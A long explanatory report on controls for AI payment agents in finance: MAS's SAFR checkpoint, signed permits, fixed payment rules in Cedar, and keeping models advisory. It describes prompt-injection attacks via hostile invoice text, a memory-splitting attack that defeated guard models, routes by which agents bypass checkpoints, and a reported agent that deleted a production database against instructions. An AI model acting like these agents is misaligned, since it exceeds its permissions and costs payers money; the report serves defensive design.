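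SAFR isn't binding, and according to Baker McKenzie (2026), it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on the paper, still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because MAS's 2018 AI principles and the projects that followed also began as voluntary work and now shape MAS's conversations with firms. This is a forecast rather than MAS policy, but the precedents make it plausible.

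Separately, MAS issued the final version of its broader guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026, and they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The requirements on oversight and risk management start on October 7, 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start on October 7, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. MAS had told parliament in August that the guidelines cover AI agents, as PYMNTS reported, and it will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

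A bank in Singapore will therefore have to show that it controls its agents' risks, but it may use a design other than SAFR. The bank will still be responsible if it buys the checkpoint from a supplier. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* reports that institutions are responsible for the AI in their services even when another company develops or runs it.

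### What an agent's identity can prove

An institution can make the identity check work by giving each agent its own private cryptographic key, which the agent's software uses to sign every proposal. The checkpoint then compares the signature with the agent's entry in the registry. Boksic notes that a registry does not help if an agent and a developer testing the same interface look identical in the logs, which happens when they share a key.

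The checkpoint also has to establish on whose behalf the agent is acting. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, describes two common mistakes. Some companies give the agent a service account with standing permissions, which any employee, including an intern, can then use through the agent. Others let the agent inherit all the permissions of the person using it, so a prompt injection can exploit everything that person is able to do. It is safer to allow only what all the relevant permissions have in common:

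allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ mandate

If an agent may prepare payments but an intern may only read balances, the agent can only read balances when it works for that intern.

An agent's software can also change after the institution approves it. Responding as an individual to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Erik P proposes tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its approved configuration. The fingerprint would cover the model, the surrounding software, the list of tools and the deployment settings. Any change, such as an unapproved tool or a substituted model, would invalidate the credentials. But a bank that rents its model can't fingerprint the model's internal values and would have to rely on the provider's version name.

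Identity checks don't detect prompt injection. If a line of white text in the bracket invoice redirects the payment, the registered agent submits the fraudulent proposal with the right key and the approved configuration. Identity determines which limits apply and who is responsible for the agent. The controls that follow have to be designed for an agent that might be under someone else's influence.

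Outside agents are harder to identify, since no single bank registers them all. In the next phase of SAFR, MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol. The Straits Times reports that it will give a bank information on the agent's identity, authority, mandate, origins and reliability, and on whom the agent represents. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International also plan to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, certify it against shared security and behavioural requirements, and keep monitoring it afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Each company already has its own protocol for agent payments, so for now a bank may have to support several.

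### Keeping payment credentials away from the agent

An agent needs a credential to submit proposals, but it should never hold one that the payment system accepts. A thief who steals the agent's credential can then only submit proposals to the checkpoint, not send money directly. If the agent also holds a payment credential, it can bypass the checkpoint.

Separating the credentials still leaves a gap between the verdict and the payment. *Governed Execution* (2026), from EmpowerID, a company that sells access-control software, lists what can go wrong in that gap: the authority may lapse, the payment details may change, or the credentials may leak. If the checkpoint approves a payment of 48,200 dollars to the supplier's account but returns only "approved" for the agent to pass on with the payment details, a hijacked agent could attach that approval to a thief's account number.

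A signed permit closes most of this gap. The checkpoint signs the exact payer, payee, account number, amount, currency and rail, together with an expiry time and a unique reference. Before paying, the payment service verifies the signature against the details it is about to send. If one digit of the account number differs, the signature doesn't match and the service refuses to pay. The expiry time limits how long a permit remains usable, and the service accepts each reference only once, so nobody can use one permit to pay the supplier twice. The service also needs a way to check whether a permit has become invalid because the customer withdrew the mandate after it was signed.

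Other designs use similar permits. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a standards body for banking software, requires a signed token of limited scope, which the issuer can revoke at any time. No instruction executes without a valid token, whatever its source. The research firm Forrester describes a simpler example from consumer payments, the Shared Payment Token that accompanied the launch of Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. The token let the AI give a merchant a limited-use reference to the buyer's payment method without exposing the underlying credentials.

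### Closing every other route to the payment system

An agent's controls are only as strong as those on its least protected way to make payments. Suppose the checkpoint limits an agent to 2,000 dollars a day, but the agent can also open the bank's website with a clerk's saved password, and the clerk may wire up to 250,000 dollars a day. The agent could then lose 252,000 dollars in a day, and it would appear in the audit log to have stayed within its limit.

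Shared credentials create such routes by accident. A developer might leave the payment service's key in a configuration file that the agent can read, or a colleague might email a password to an inbox that the agent monitors. The payment system then receives a valid credential and can't distinguish the agent from the payment service. Moving the key to a safer place doesn't solve the problem if a copy remains, so the institution has to cancel the old key and issue a new one.

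A second payment interface can also let an agent avoid the checkpoint. Many companies can pay suppliers through an API, a website and a file upload that sends hundreds of payments at once. A checkpoint that covers only the API doesn't stop an agent with access to the upload folder. Disused interfaces are especially dangerous because nobody watches them. Boksic reports that 17% of the endpoints (addresses at which software accepts requests) that Treblle tracks were live but received no legitimate traffic, and that 47% of APIs handled requests without any authentication. These figures come from a vendor that sells the remedy and aren't specific to banks, but they are a reason to list every interface before relying on a checkpoint at one of them.

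SAFR allows two ways of connecting agents, which differ in how easy they are to bypass. With native integration, according to Fintech News Singapore, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the API calls that existing agents make. Native integration gives the checkpoint more information, including the agent's stated reason, but if only the agent's record triggers the check, a payment without a record goes unchecked. A gateway catches the call whether or not the agent cooperates, but it captures little of the agent's reasoning and misses calls that take a different network path. Either way, the payment system should accept instructions only from the payment service, so that a call that bypasses the checkpoint fails because it lacks a credential.

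Products that only monitor agents can't serve as this checkpoint. According to the documentation for Gait, a control tool from Clyra AI, a control can block a call only if it intercepts the call before the agent's tool runs. Without that interception, Gait can still observe and report, but an instant transfer has settled by then.

For retail banks, the largest bypass is an outside agent logging in with the customer's password, because no agent checkpoint applies in the customer's channel. Chia advised consumers in November not to share their login details, and he wants banks to use the "know your agent" information to set up a dedicated secure channel for agents. This would make outside agents pass through a checkpoint, if banks could also keep them out of the ordinary login.

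Technical measures can't close every route around the checkpoint, because some routes go through people. An agent that can send email could ask an accounts clerk to pay an invoice by hand, and a busy clerk might do it. The institution should therefore apply the same payee and amount rules to payments that staff enter, however the request reached them.

### Facts that the checkpoint must look up independently

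Even if every payment goes through the checkpoint, the verdict is only as reliable as the information in the proposal. The agent fills in the proposal, so any value in it could be a misreading or the result of a prompt injection. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that a sophisticated injection can fabricate an internally consistent agent trace.

In the bracket case, the injected text could lead the agent to report that the invoice matches the purchase order, that the goods arrived and that an employee confirmed the new account number by phone. Because these statements support one another, a checkpoint that tests only whether the envelope is complete and consistent would approve the payment. To catch the fraud, the checkpoint has to compare the account number with a record that the agent didn't write.

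| Fact the verdict depends on | Where the checkpoint should look | What could happen if it relied on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer allows | The stored mandate | The agent exceeds its permission |
| The supplier's account number | The list of approved payees | A thief receives the money |
| The amount owed | The purchase order and delivery record | The customer pays an inflated invoice |
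| The total already paid today | The checkpoint's own records | Many small payments exceed the daily limit |
| The available balance | The bank's ledger | The account goes overdrawn |
| A person's approval | The approval system, under that person's own login | An unapproved payment goes through |

The records that the checkpoint compares with a proposed payment are independent only if the agent can't change them. If the agent can edit purchase orders, it can raise an order to match an inflated invoice, and the invoice will pass the comparison. The institution therefore has to check the agent's write access to every system the checkpoint reads from, including systems that don't handle payments.

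Boksic suggests authenticating the envelope against a separate record of API traffic. If the agent claims to have fetched the delivery record but the traffic shows no such request, the claim is false. This helps detect invented steps, but it doesn't help when the agent really did retrieve a fraudulent document, since the traffic record and the trace would agree.

The checkpoint has no independent source for some of the agent's statements, such as its reason for preferring one payment date to another or its claim that a payment is for "urgent replacement parts." It can keep these explanations for a human reviewer, but no rule should allow a payment because of them.

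### Delay, integration work and outages

If the checkpoint checks identity, mandate, payee, balance and the day's total one after another, and each check takes 50 milliseconds, it adds a quarter of a second to the payment. It can run several of the look-ups at once, so that those take only as long as the slowest one. The delay doesn't matter for an invoice due in thirty days, but a card issuer has to answer within seconds and fit other checks into that time. SAFR's log records how long each stage takes, which helps an institution find the slow one.

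The obvious ways to speed up the checkpoint can weaken its checks. A stored copy of the payee list is faster to read than the original, but it may still include a supplier that an employee removed five minutes ago. Handling many proposals at once can let payments exceed the daily limit. Suppose the limit is 60,000 dollars and two agents propose payments of 48,200 and 20,000 dollars at the same time. If the checkpoint reads the day's total as zero both times, it approves both, and the customer pays 68,200 dollars. To prevent this, the checkpoint has to reserve the amount in the same step as it approves the payment, so that it tests the next proposal against the new total. *From Tasks to Teams*, an evaluation of agents built on six models for finance, shopping and transactional services, found stale data, timing conflicts between agents and fragility under heavy API load, none of which appeared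 in ordinary benchmark scores.

Integration is probably the largest cost. The checkpoint needs connections to the agent registry, the mandates, the payee list, the purchasing system and the ledger, which in many companies come from different suppliers and use different formats. Boksic warns that a SAFR pilot can become an eighteen-month infrastructure project if an institution tries to build its API traffic monitoring and decision rules together. He has an interest in selling the monitoring, but monitoring traffic and setting decision rules are separate tasks. A company with one agent and one payment API could start with a much smaller system, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

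The checkpoint also becomes something that can break. To be safe it has to fail closed, which means refusing payments when a control is unavailable or uncertain. Suppose each payment depends on five components: the registry, the rulebook, the engine, the log and the payment service. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work together for

0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

of the time. That amounts to about 44 hours of stopped payments a year, compared with about nine hours for a single component. Backup copies of each component reduce the figure but add to the cost.

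A late payment to the bracket supplier might incur a small fee, but a missed payroll or late loan payment could do real damage. During an outage, the better fallback is for authorised employees to make urgent payments through the bank's ordinary channel, with their own credentials and the usual approvals, while the agent's proposals wait. There will be pressure to let the agent pay directly for an hour instead, but that would remove the controls while nobody can see what the agent is doing.

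If the connection drops just after the payment service sends the 48,200 dollars, the service may not receive confirmation of whether the transfer went through. Resending it could pay the supplier twice, but doing nothing could leave the invoice unpaid. The service should first use the permit's unique reference to check the status of the original transfer, and send another only if the payment system confirms that the original failed.

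## Writing the fixed rules for amounts, payees and timing

The checkpoint can apply only the rules that someone has written for it, and most payment policies start as ordinary prose. Suppose a company's finance manual lets the agent pay approved suppliers for goods received, up to €10,000 per payment and €25,000 a day, and forbids paying suspicious invoices. A programmer can turn most of this into tests, but the ban on suspicious invoices is harder because the manual doesn't define "suspicious".

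### Which parts of a policy can become fixed rules

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, IBM Research, 2026) sorts policies by how precisely they are defined and how reliably software can enforce them. It calls enforcement "hard" if it is deterministic and "soft" if it depends on a statistical or generative model, which may fail. Hard enforcement suits a list of forbidden words, but soft enforcement is the best available for a ban on hateful speech, because a model has to interpret each message.

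By this test, the two limits and the list of approved suppliers can become fixed rules, while identifying suspicious invoices requires a model-based check or a person. A company can often make a vague phrase more exact. "Goods received" becomes testable if the company requires a delivery record that covers the quantity on the invoice. A rule can also check for a recently changed account number, though that is only one sign of a suspicious invoice.

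Baracaldo's main warning is about exact policies that developers enforce only through a prompt, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Anyone can type "never pay more than €10,000" into a prompt, and the model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. If a model complied 99.9% of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 occasions would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

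Baracaldo describes one incident in which an agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She also cites tests in which agents ran into simulated errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agents did something dangerous, such as bypassing access controls, although nobody was attacking them. A payments agent could run into a similar error when a purchase order is missing.

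Having a second model enforce the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In an attack called FragFuse, which Baracaldo also reviews, researchers split a forbidden instruction into pieces and mixed them with harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, as well as three separate guard systems that rely on language models.

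Telling the agent about the limits is still useful, because it will then send fewer proposals that the checkpoint has to reject. Baracaldo's paper is a survey and doesn't measure how often payment agents ignore such instructions, but her argument doesn't depend on that figure. A limit on amounts is easy to enforce in code, so a company has little reason to accept even a small failure rate.

### From a sentence to a test

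The checkpoint permits a payment only if every condition c is true:

permit = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and". To fail closed, the checkpoint has to treat a condition that it can't evaluate as false.

When a payment fails a condition, the checkpoint escalates it if a person could properly approve it, and denies it otherwise. An invoice for €10,400 from a long-standing supplier may be valid, so it should go to a person. The checkpoint should deny a payment to a payee on the company's blocked list.

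*A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) gives a worked sequence of such tests. It is one inventor's draft, not an internet standard, but the order is sensible. The software first denies any proposal that is malformed, repeated, based on an old version of the rules, outside the mandate or directed to a blocked payee. It then compares the amount with the ceiling, and only that test can lead to escalation. A busy approver therefore cannot approve a blocked payee by mistake.

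Programmers also have to settle details that the manual leaves open. "Up to €10,000" presumably includes a payment of exactly €10,000, but a rule that tests for "less than 10,000" would stop it. The rule must check the currency too, because 9,900 pounds is worth more than 10,000 euros. It must also reject negative amounts, because a proposal for minus €9,900 is below the limit and, if it went through, could reduce the day's total and make room for another payment.

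### What each rule needs

The table shows a possible set of rules for the company. The two limits on amounts come from its manual, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Rule | The payment passes if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Per-payment limit | The amount is above zero and at most €10,000 | Escalate, or deny if zero or negative |
| Daily limit | Today's total, including this payment, is at most €25,000 | Escalate |
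| Frequency | The agent has made no more than ten proposals today | Deny and alert staff |
| Approved payee | The supplier's identifier and account number match the approved list | Deny |
| Waiting period | The account number has been on the list for at least 48 hours | Escalate |
| Duplicate | The company hasn't already paid this invoice | Escalate |
| Sanctions | The payee doesn't resemble anyone on the current list | Hold for compliance staff |
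| Purpose | An open purchase order and a delivery record support the invoice | Deny |

A per-payment limit encourages an agent to split payments. An agent that can't pay a €10,400 invoice in one go might propose two payments of €5,200, simply because that completes its task. The checkpoint should therefore add up all the payments for an invoice and apply the limit to the total.

Frequency limits catch faults that amount limits catch too slowly. If a bug makes the agent pay a €60 bill once a minute, the agent takes almost seven hours to reach a €25,000 limit, but a limit of ten payments a day stops it after ten minutes. The count should include rejected proposals, to limit the agent's retries.

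The approved-payee rule should compare identifiers and account numbers, not names, because two suppliers can share a name. The documentation for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, warns against identifiers that an organisation can reuse. If an employee called Alice leaves and a new Alice gets the same username, the newcomer inherits any permissions that nobody removed. A reused supplier number would cause the same problem.

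A 48-hour waiting period gives the real supplier, or a colleague, time to notice a fraudulent change before money goes out. The period has to restart whenever the account number changes. If it starts only when the company first adds the supplier, a thief can change the details of a long-standing supplier and get paid the same day. A thief can still wait out the 48 hours, so the rule helps only if someone reviews the changes during that time.

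Duplicate payments arise when software resends a proposal after a lost connection, or when a supplier sends the same invoice twice and the agent prepares a separate proposal each time. A unique reference catches the resend if the software reuses it. Das points out that an attacker can supply a new reference, and prefers a fingerprint of the payment details. The details must be in a standard format so that 150, 150.0 and 150.00 euros produce the same fingerprint.

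A fingerprint doesn't catch a repeated invoice if the agent reads one copy as €9,900 and the other as €9,090. To catch it, the checkpoint should search for earlier payments with the same supplier and invoice number, ignoring spaces and punctuation in the number. A match may be legitimate, for example when the company is paying in instalments, so a person should decide whether to release the payment.

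A sanctions rule that requires identical text will miss a listed name that is spelled differently, and a looser rule will stop payments to innocent people with similar names. The comparison can still be a fixed rule if it uses a set formula for similarity and a set threshold. Compliance staff should resolve possible matches, and the agent should have no way to clear one. The checkpoint also needs to record which version of the list it used, in case someone later asks why a payment went through.

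The purpose rule is the easiest to write badly. If it only checks that the agent has entered "invoice" in the purpose field, a hijacked agent will pass by entering that word. The rule has to compare the payment with records that the agent can't change. It also has to prevent the agent from using authority granted for one purpose for another. Das lists using invoice authority for payroll as a failure in its own right, even when the payer, the agent and the credentials are all valid.

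### Three payments of €9,900

Suppose a hijacked agent proposes three payments of €9,900 in one day. The €10,000 per-payment limit alone would allow all three. With the daily limit, the checkpoint allows the first two, which total €19,800, but stops the third because it would bring the total to €29,700.

This works if the proposals arrive one after another. If the second and third arrive together, two checks can each read a total of €9,900, add €9,900 to get €19,800, and approve, so the company pays €29,700. If 100 such proposals arrived at the start of the day and every check read a total of zero, the company could pay €990,000.

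The reservation that prevents this has to be atomic, meaning that the test and the update are one indivisible step. Let S be the amount already paid today, R the amount reserved for approved payments that are still in progress, a the new amount and L the daily limit:

if S + R + a ≤ L, then R becomes R + a

The database makes the third proposal wait until the second is finished. The third check then reads €19,800 and rejects the proposal. If a company runs the checkpoint in two data centres, it must either have both use the same total or give each centre half the limit. Splitting the limit is safe, but one centre may reject a good payment while the other has not used all of its half.

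When the payment system confirms a payment, the checkpoint moves the amount from R to S. If the payment has definitely failed, the checkpoint releases the reservation. If the result is unknown, the checkpoint has to keep the reservation, because the money may already have gone. Das recommends recording an authorisation as used and pending before sending the payment, and marking it as posted afterwards. After a crash, the software can read this record before retrying.

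### The largest possible loss

If the daily limit holds, the company can calculate the most that a faulty or hijacked agent could lose before someone stops it. For a daily limit L and D days until the payments stop,

maximum loss = L × D

With a limit of €25,000 and three days, the maximum is €75,000. Like the earlier cap of 2,000 dollars a day, this figure doesn't depend on how reliable the model is, but it does depend on several assumptions:

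- Every payment goes through the checkpoint, and the checkpoint reserves money atomically.
- A "day" means any period of 24 hours. If the limit resets at midnight, 72 hours starting at noon on Monday cover parts of four calendar days, and the agent could pay out €100,000.
- The limit applies to the account as a whole. Four agents with separate limits of €25,000 could lose €300,000 in three days.
- Nobody raises the limit during that time. Payments above the limit that a person approves are also outside the calculation.
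- D runs until the payments actually stop. If an employee notices the fraud on Friday evening but nobody can switch off the agent until Monday, the weekend counts.

Finding problems sooner reduces the maximum loss as much as lowering the limit does, without blocking legitimate payments. If staff compare the agent's payments with the bank statement every day and can stop it at once, the maximum loss falls to €25,000. If finding problems still took three days, the company would have to cut the daily limit to about €8,300 to get the same result, and many of its invoices are larger than that.

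The formula is much less useful for small, slow losses. A fraud of €500 a month might go unnoticed for a year, and the formula would give a maximum loss of more than €9 million. A monthly limit helps. If the company also allows the agent at most €150,000 in any 30 days, that figure becomes the maximum loss for any problem that lasts between six and 30 days.

### Writing the rules in Cedar

A company could write all these tests in ordinary program code, but a policy language makes them easier to read, review and change. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed the open-source policy language Cedar for this purpose and uses it in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that intercepts each request and evaluates it outside the agent's code. AgentCore's policy feature became generally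 available in March 2026.

A simplified version of the company's rule might look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payments-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.input.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 1000000 &&
  ["supplier-017", "supplier-441"].contains(context.input.payeeId)
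};
```

The first part identifies who is asking, which tool they want to use and through which gateway. The second part lists the conditions, joined by &&, which means "and". The amount is in whole cents, so €10,000 is written as 1,000,000.

Cedar has permit rules and forbid rules. It returns "Allow" if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Otherwise, it returns "Deny". The order of the rules makes no difference. Since Cedar has no third result for escalation, the checkpoint needs to run a second check after a denial to determine whether the rules let the agent submit the payment for a person's approval.

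If Cedar can't evaluate a rule, perhaps because a field is missing, it skips that rule. Skipping a permit rule is usually safe, because the payment is then refused unless another permit rule allows it, but skipping a forbid rule can let through a payment that should be blocked. Suppose one rule permits payments to approved suppliers and another forbids payments to certain countries. If a proposed payment to an approved supplier has no country field, Cedar skips the second rule and the payment goes ahead.

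Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that one faulty rule wouldn't block every request in a working application. That is reasonable for a photo-sharing site but a poor choice for payments. Cedar reports any errors along with its answer, so the checkpoint can refuse a payment if an error occurs. A company can also check its rules beforehand against a schema, a description of the fields that each request must contain. This catches many such errors, including rules that use an optional field without first testing that it exists.

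Cedar is simple enough for software to analyse all the rules mathematically. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the analysis can find a rule that never allows anything, a rule that allows everything, or two rules that conflict. It can also compare old and new versions. In one of AWS's examples, a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exception to limited-edition orders above 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the analysis identifies the new rule as more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. A payments team could make the same mistake by changing "except new suppliers" to "except new suppliers above €5,000".

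AWS also lets staff describe a rule in plain English. A language model translates the description into Cedar, and the analysis then checks the result. This is safer than asking a model to judge each payment, because staff can read the rule before using it. But if the model mistranslates the description and nobody notices, the gateway will apply the wrong rule every time.

The AgentCore gateway can't enforce everything in the table above by itself. AWS's *Schema constraints* states that gateway rules can use only the caller's identity and the inputs to the tool call. They can't look up how much the agent has already spent today, so another component has to hold the running total. AWS's sources also seem inconsistent on whether a rule can use the current time. An example in its blog post uses the system time to refuse refunds more than 90 days after an order, but the documentation doesn't allow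 that field. A waiting period written this way should be tested before anyone relies on it.

The model supplies the rules' inputs. The agent gains nothing by misstating the amount, because the payment tool will use the same figure that the rule tested. But an input such as "goods received: yes" can change the verdict without changing the payment, so no rule should rely on such an input.

### Session budgets in AgentCore payments

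AWS has built the running total into a separate service that agents use to buy data, software services and web content, often for less than a dollar at a time. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced the service's full release on August 18. Agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The service shows how to enforce a budget outside the model, though it isn't a way to pay a €9,900 invoice.

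When the agent requests a paid web page, the website replies with a price and a wallet address. The service checks that the request is valid, compares the price with the remaining budget and signs the transaction, according to AWS's *Process a payment*. The agent's software then requests the page again with proof of payment. The budget belongs to a "session", which also has an expiry time. An example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows 100 dollars in 60 minutes. Once the budget or the time runs out, the service refuses further payments, regardless of the prompt. If the service deducts money from the budget but then fails to sign the transaction, that payment doesn't count against the budget, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*.

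The budget is optional, so a developer has to remember to set one. It also applies to only one session. AWS offers a setting that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default limit. If software opened a new 100-dollar session every hour, the agent could spend 2,400 dollars a day, and more if the software opened several at once. To apply the loss formula, a company therefore has to limit the number of sessions as well as the budget for each.

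AWS provides a way to keep the agent from renewing its own budget. Its *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* describes one role that manages sessions but can't make payments, and a separate role that makes them. This works only if the company doesn't give the agent's software both roles.

Developers are also partly responsible for preventing duplicate payments. A payment request can include a token that identifies repeats, but in AWS's *ProcessPayment* the token is optional and the caller supplies it. If the software creates a new token for each retry, the token won't identify the second request as a repeat.

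A budget also doesn't check who receives the money. The website supplies the wallet address, so a malicious site could take whatever remains of the session's budget. A company may accept that risk when the budget is a few dollars. For larger amounts, it would need an approved-payee rule, or it could switch off automatic payment, which is on by default, and have a person or its own code check each request.

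### Bad payments that pass every rule

Some bad payments will pass even when the checkpoint applies every rule correctly. In the simplest case, the agent makes a mistake within the limits. Das notes that an agent with permission to pay approved suppliers can still choose the wrong supplier or the wrong invoice total. Suppose the agent confuses two approved suppliers with similar names and sends €8,000 to the wrong one. The payee rule and both limits allow it. Comparing the payment with the purchase order would probably catch the error, but a company that buys legal advice or cleaning services may have no delivery record to compare.

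The rules in the table also miss fraud that begins before the payment. If a dishonest employee adds a fake supplier, creates purchase orders for it and records deliveries that never happened, all the facts in the checkpoint's sources will match. No one will object during the waiting period, because there is no real supplier to complain. A fraud score might flag the supplier as unusual.

If a company approves a supplier in January and criminals take over the supplier's bank account in June, payments to it will still pass the payee rule because the account number hasn't changed. Removing suppliers that the company hasn't paid for a year would reduce the number of accounts open to this kind of abuse, but it would add some work when an old supplier returns.

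Rules also go out of date. A manager might raise the per-payment limit to €40,000 for a large order in December and forget to lower it again. The daily limit would still stop most of the damage, unless the manager had raised that too. A temporary exception should therefore have an expiry date in the rule itself, so that the old limit returns automatically.

Finally, a rule can be wrong from the start. If someone types an extra zero and sets the limit at €100,000, Cedar's schema check will accept it, because €100,000 is a valid amount. Cedar's developers use a mathematical model of the language, and automatic tests that compare the software with it, to show that the software evaluates rules correctly. But they state clearly that users are responsible for writing the right rules. Someone other than the person who typed a new limit should check it against the finance manual.

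## Restricting the generative model to advice

Under tiered control, a generative model writes the proposal, and a fixed rule can test only what the proposal contains. Whether the model remains advisory therefore depends on what its output can do.

### What makes a model advisory

An advisory model has no payment credentials and returns its answers in a fixed format. The software that receives them treats them as untrusted input, as a website treats text typed into a form. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the underlying principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any consequential action. A supplier's invoice is untrusted material, so anything the model writes after reading one is also untrusted.

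For the 48,200-dollar bracket invoice, the format might look like this:

```
{
  "supplierId": "supplier-017",
  "invoiceNumber": "INV-2207",
  "amountCents": 4820000,
  "payOn": "2026-11-20",
  "note": "Matches the purchase order and delivery record."
}
```

The receiving code rejects extra fields and checks that the supplier exists, that the amount is positive and that the date isn't in the past. The format has no field for an account number, so a hijacked model can't fill in a thief's. The note is the weak spot because it can hold any sentence. The software should display it as plain text without working links, and no program should act on it.

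In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested how much such controls matter when an attack misleads the model. In 30 malicious scenarios, an attacking program rewrote its planted text after each failure, for three rounds. The target, a DeepSeek model, proposed the harmful action in 53.3% of cases. None of these actions took effect, because the software required a confirmation event that only the platform could record. In a separate test, a prompt warning combined with a keyword filter also stopped every attack, but it blocked all 20 legitimate tasks. Yin built both the tests and the defences, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

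### Four useful kinds of advice

Extracting fields from invoices is probably the model's most useful job, since suppliers' layouts differ and ordinary software handles unfamiliar ones poorly. Code can check much of the result. If the model reads 4,000 brackets at $12.05 each and a total of $42,800, multiplying gives $48,200 and reveals the swapped digits. The comparison with the delivery record is still necessary because arithmetic can't show whether the brackets arrived.

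A model can also explain a charge. If a customer asks about an abbreviated shop name on a card statement, the model could identify the shop from the bank's merchant records. A wrong answer moves no money, but it might lead the customer to miss the deadline for disputing a fraudulent charge. The bank should show the merchant record next to the explanation and keep the dispute button available whatever the model writes.

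Proposing a payment date means weighing the money saved by paying early against the need to keep cash available. If the bracket supplier offers a 2% discount for paying within ten days, the manufacturer saves 964 dollars by doing so. Code should calculate the saving, and the model can add information from the supplier's emails, such as a request to delay payment until a replacement delivery arrives.

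Finally, a model can summarise an alert that would otherwise take an employee several minutes to read. The danger is that the summary can describe the payment accurately but omit an important fact, such as a change to the supplier's account number the day before.

### A payment system made of several agents

*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026), a February paper from Singapore Management University and Mastercard, describes a way to keep a model from rewriting payment details. A conversational agent receives a request such as "Take me to payment checkout" and passes it to either a card supervisor or a payment supervisor, which passes it to a routing agent. The routing agent starts a workflow to register a card, retrieve a saved card or make a payment. Conventional functions carry out each workflow, and another agent summarises the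 result for the user.

When a workflow needs card details, it pauses and prompts the user for them. The user replies in ordinary language, and code validates the reply, partly with a checksum called the Luhn check. Starting from the right of the card number, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total must be divisible by 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. If someone types 7 instead of the last 1, the total is 36 and the workflow stops.

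The check catches any single wrong digit, but it doesn't show whose card it is, so a real card used by a thief also passes. The pause is meant to collect information, so it doesn't count as approval either.

After validation, the software saves the card details in state variables, which later functions read directly. If the model's summary gives the wrong last four digits, the payment still uses the stored card. Each agent can access only the variables assigned to its role, so an agent that handles conversation doesn't need access to the full card number.

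Chua and colleagues tested the system with 1,000 requests, 250 for each of the three workflows and 250 unrelated to payments, such as a request for a joke. The system succeeded if it started the right workflow and saved or retrieved the right information, or if it started no workflow for an irrelevant request. They ran 11 models, and the results for four of them show how much the choice of model matters.

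| Model | Register a card | Retrieve a card | Make a payment | Reject an irrelevant request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.4% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.6% | 35.2% | 39.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 10.4% | 4.0% | 100% |

Qwen3 succeeded Qwen2.5 but did far worse on two of the tasks, so a company that upgrades its model has to test the whole system again. Llama's failures were mostly harmless because the request stopped at one of the first two levels and no workflow began. Its first agent also forwarded most of the irrelevant requests instead of rejecting them, but none started a workflow.

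GPT-4.1's perfect score on payments is weaker evidence than it looks. With no failures in 250 independent attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). The irrelevant requests were also easy to recognise. A harder test would be "What would happen if I paid this today?", which mentions a payment without asking for one.

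The payment functions were simulated, and the test left out authentication by the card issuer. Chua and colleagues report no tests with an attacker and leave security guardrails to future work. Their claim that critical information "can never be tampered or hallucinated" is too strong, because storing a value in a variable also preserves any error in it. The routing agent also decides when to start the payment workflow, so a company would have to put a checkpoint between that agent and the payment function to make the system advisory.

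### One invoice with a false bank account

Suppose criminals send the manufacturer a copy of the bracket invoice, changing only the supplier's account number, from one ending in 4471 to one ending in 9026. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for AI agents, describes a similar fraud in which hidden text in an invoice makes an assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. The criminals here don't need hidden text, because a model that reads the altered invoice correctly will pick up their account number.

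In one version of the system, the output format includes an account number, and the model copies 9026 into the proposal. The number has the right length, the supplier's name is familiar and the amount matches the purchase order. If the approved-payee rule compares account numbers, the checkpoint denies the payment. If it compares only names, the proposal goes to an approver, who sees nothing unusual and approves it. The instant transfer is final within seconds, and the manufacturer loses 48,200 dollars even though the model made no mistake.

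In the other version, the model returns only "supplier-017". The checkpoint looks up that supplier in a record that an employee verified and the agent can't edit. It finds the account ending in 4471 and puts that account's number in the signed permit, so the payment service never receives the false number.

The software should still extract the account number from the invoice, but only to compare it with the number on record, never to decide where to send the payment. A mismatch is a strong sign of fraud, and other parts of the invoice may be false too, so the payment should wait until someone has investigated.

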